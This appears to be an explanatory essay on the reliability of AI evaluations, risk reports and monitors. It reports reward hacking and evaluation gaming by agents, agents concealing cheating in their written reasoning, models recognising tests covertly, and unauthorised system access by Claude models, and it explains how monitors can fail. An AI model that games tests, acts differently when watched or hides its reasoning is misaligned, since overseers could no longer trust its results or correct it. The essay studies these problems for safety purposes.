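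A comparison of two models can be more precise than the uncertainty ranges of their separate scores suggest. Suppose that one model gets 80% and another 82% on the same 1,000 independent questions. If the better model gets 40 questions right that the other gets wrong, and the other gets 20 right that the better model gets wrong, the standard error of the difference is only 0.8 points, and the gap is unlikely to be chance. If the counts are 170 and 150, the standard error is 1.8 points and the gap could easily be chance. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so readers cannot tell which case applies if a developer publishes only those scores.

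Error bars are especially wide when few test tasks are hard enough to challenge the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours.

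None of these formulas accounts for contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in the model's training data. Suppose a fifth of the questions were in the training data, and the model gets all of those right but only 60% of the rest. Its score is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. With a million questions, the error bar would be close to zero, but the score would still be eight points too high. Testers can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. A score of 60% on 200 new questions, against 68% on 1,000 old ones, is a difference of about two standard errors, just enough to suspect contamination.

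### Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

A benchmark with plenty of fresh questions may still have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. A high score supports a claim about reasoning only if the task and the metric are good proxies for it.

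Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then selected 445 and reviewed them in detail.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested (among papers that give one) | 47.8% |
| Tasks are complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
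| All tasks come from data that happened to be at hand | 12.3% |
| Scoring relies at least partly on exact matches | 81.3% |
| The paper gives uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| The paper presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| The paper compares the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Some of these figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether a paper reports uncertainty should be easier to judge than whether a definition is contested, so the 16.0% is probably among the more reliable figures, and it shows a serious weakness. The review does not cover tests that developers have built since 2024 or keep private.

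AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model that scores well on them may not do as well on problems with larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks require a particular output format, and a model can lose marks for the format even when its answer is correct.

Safety benchmarks are harder to validate because they often target contested concepts such as "harmlessness". A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful answers.

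*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from the social sciences. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Suppose two honesty benchmarks have a correlation of 0.3 with each other across many models, but each has a correlation of 0.8 with a mathematics benchmark. The honesty benchmarks would seem to measure general capability more than honesty, and a rise in a developer's reported "honesty" scores would mostly reflect its models becoming more capable.

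### When a model can recognise a test

Every inference from a test to actual use assumes that the system behaves the same way in both. This assumption failed when Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Programmers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

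Models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from late 2025, cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The problem is manageable when a model writes that it suspects a test, because testers can count those cases. It is worse when a model recognizes a test without saying so, and in 2026 researchers found evidence of this too.

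*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns a language model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, into text. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activation accurate. When the researchers applied the tool to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test, although its output did not mention one. Training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the text alone would be weak evidence, and the researchers corroborated their findings with independent methods.

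A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, which is difficult to establish. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the institute's tests, but disagree about whether the cause was better training or recognition of the tests. Either cause would produce the same good results, so more tests of the same kind could not distinguish between them.

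A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken a reliability claim. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below 0.1%. If the model recognised 80% of the tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 600 are informative, and the limit rises to 0.5%. Testers rarely know what share of the tests the model recognised, so they cannot make this correction with any confidence.

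A model can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. This was an ordinary engineering failure that routine verification of the test environment could have caught.

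### Agents that behave differently in a team

An accurate test of one agent may not predict what several agents do together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score, with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

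When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Suppose a tester finds that an agent working alone cheats in 7% of rounds, and so predicts that a team of 16 will produce about one cheat per round. But the chance that at least one agent cheats in the first round is 69%, and if the others then see that cheat accepted, about 15 agents cheat in the next. The tester wrongly assumed that the agents act independently, as engineers once did with redundant programs. An agent's input includes its teammates' work, so a test without teammates draws inputs from the wrong operational profile.

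Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record. Warnings worked better. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. But when a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

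Small changes in the instructions also changed how often agents cheated, so even the rate for a single agent was not a fixed property of the model. When the instructions for agents working alone included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated, compared with the earlier 7%. When Vaid left that sentence out for agents in teams with an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated.

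Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a test that only a cheat could pass, so these rates are not estimates of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Cheating did not always spread. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the rest, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

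The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, which puts its cheating rate in that condition below about 3.6%. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. The experiments are still strong evidence that anyone who deploys a team of agents has to test the team as a whole.

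### From safety cases to risk reports

Frontier developers have begun to write documents that resemble safety cases. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous capabilities, requires an "affirmative case" about misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) once its models cross a certain threshold. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), written as practice for such a case, assessed the company's models of summer 2025 and found a very low but not negligible risk of actions that contribute to a catastrophe.

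They called the document a risk report because "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance. This is honest, but a report that describes whatever risk its writers find has no limit it can fail to meet, so somebody else must decide whether that risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is much longer, at 186 pages, and covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". It also mentions that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The gap suggests that an assumption in a safety argument can be false for most of a year before the developer notices.

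*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how the argument about misalignment works. In simplified form, it adds up the risk from three kinds of misalignment:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_k P(\text{kind } k \text{ occurs}) \times \text{harm if it does} \times P(\text{safeguards fail})$$

| Kind of misalignment | How likely it is | Expected harm | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
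| Known from past behaviour | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, in particular contexts | Combined with harm | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across most contexts | Very low | No separate claim | Somewhat low |

Most of these ratings depend on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. If that is true, the fact that Anthropic has found no severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. If π is the probability of severe misalignment before testing, and *d* is the chance that the tests would reveal it, the probability after finding nothing is

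$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}$$

If π were 10%, for example, the probability would fall to about 0.6% with *d* at 95%, but only to 5.3% with *d* at 50%. The argument therefore depends heavily on *d*, and a model capable enough to be dangerous is also likely to be harder to catch. Anthropic lists as a limitation that covert capabilities and evaluation awareness may both be greater than it believes. The report also includes a review by Claude, which is hardly independent.

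### What outside reviewers concluded

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed the misalignment section in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

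A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its aims, so limited capability is a reasonable argument for safety. But the argument has to be made again for each more capable model, and it needs tests that the model fails. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Relying partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement may well be right, but it is weaker evidence than a failed test.

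A record of safe use is also weak evidence of safety. In its review of an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR relied partly on several weeks of deployment without a major incident. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other evidence should put the chance of another equally long period without a major incident at 50%.

Access limits what reviewers can do. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions. Anthropic shared far more data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk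 Report* (2026) drew on the same access. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders have to trust METR's reasoning because they cannot check it as they could check SMIRK's published safety case.

### Monitors that read internal activity

Developers often monitor agents by reading the reasoning the agents write out as they work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns that this method may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

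Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from seeking a complete account of how networks work to safety research that may be useful within 6 to 18 months. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

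Such a monitor is hard to validate because confirmed cases of serious misbehaviour are rare. After the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The process found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Even if those four were a fair sample, finding them all shows, with 95% confidence, only that the process misses fewer than about 53% of such incidents. The same shortage of examples would make it hard to validate a monitor that reads activations instead of transcripts.

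Researchers can create more examples by training a model to misbehave. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents using their tool were better than other agents at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Planting faults in this way is a form of mutation testing and has the same weakness, since planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

Developers can also make a monitor unreliable by training against it. Vaid describes 2025 experiments in which researchers made a monitor of written reasoning part of the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it. Training against a monitor of activations might have a similar effect, so developers should keep some monitors out of training, as they do with test data.
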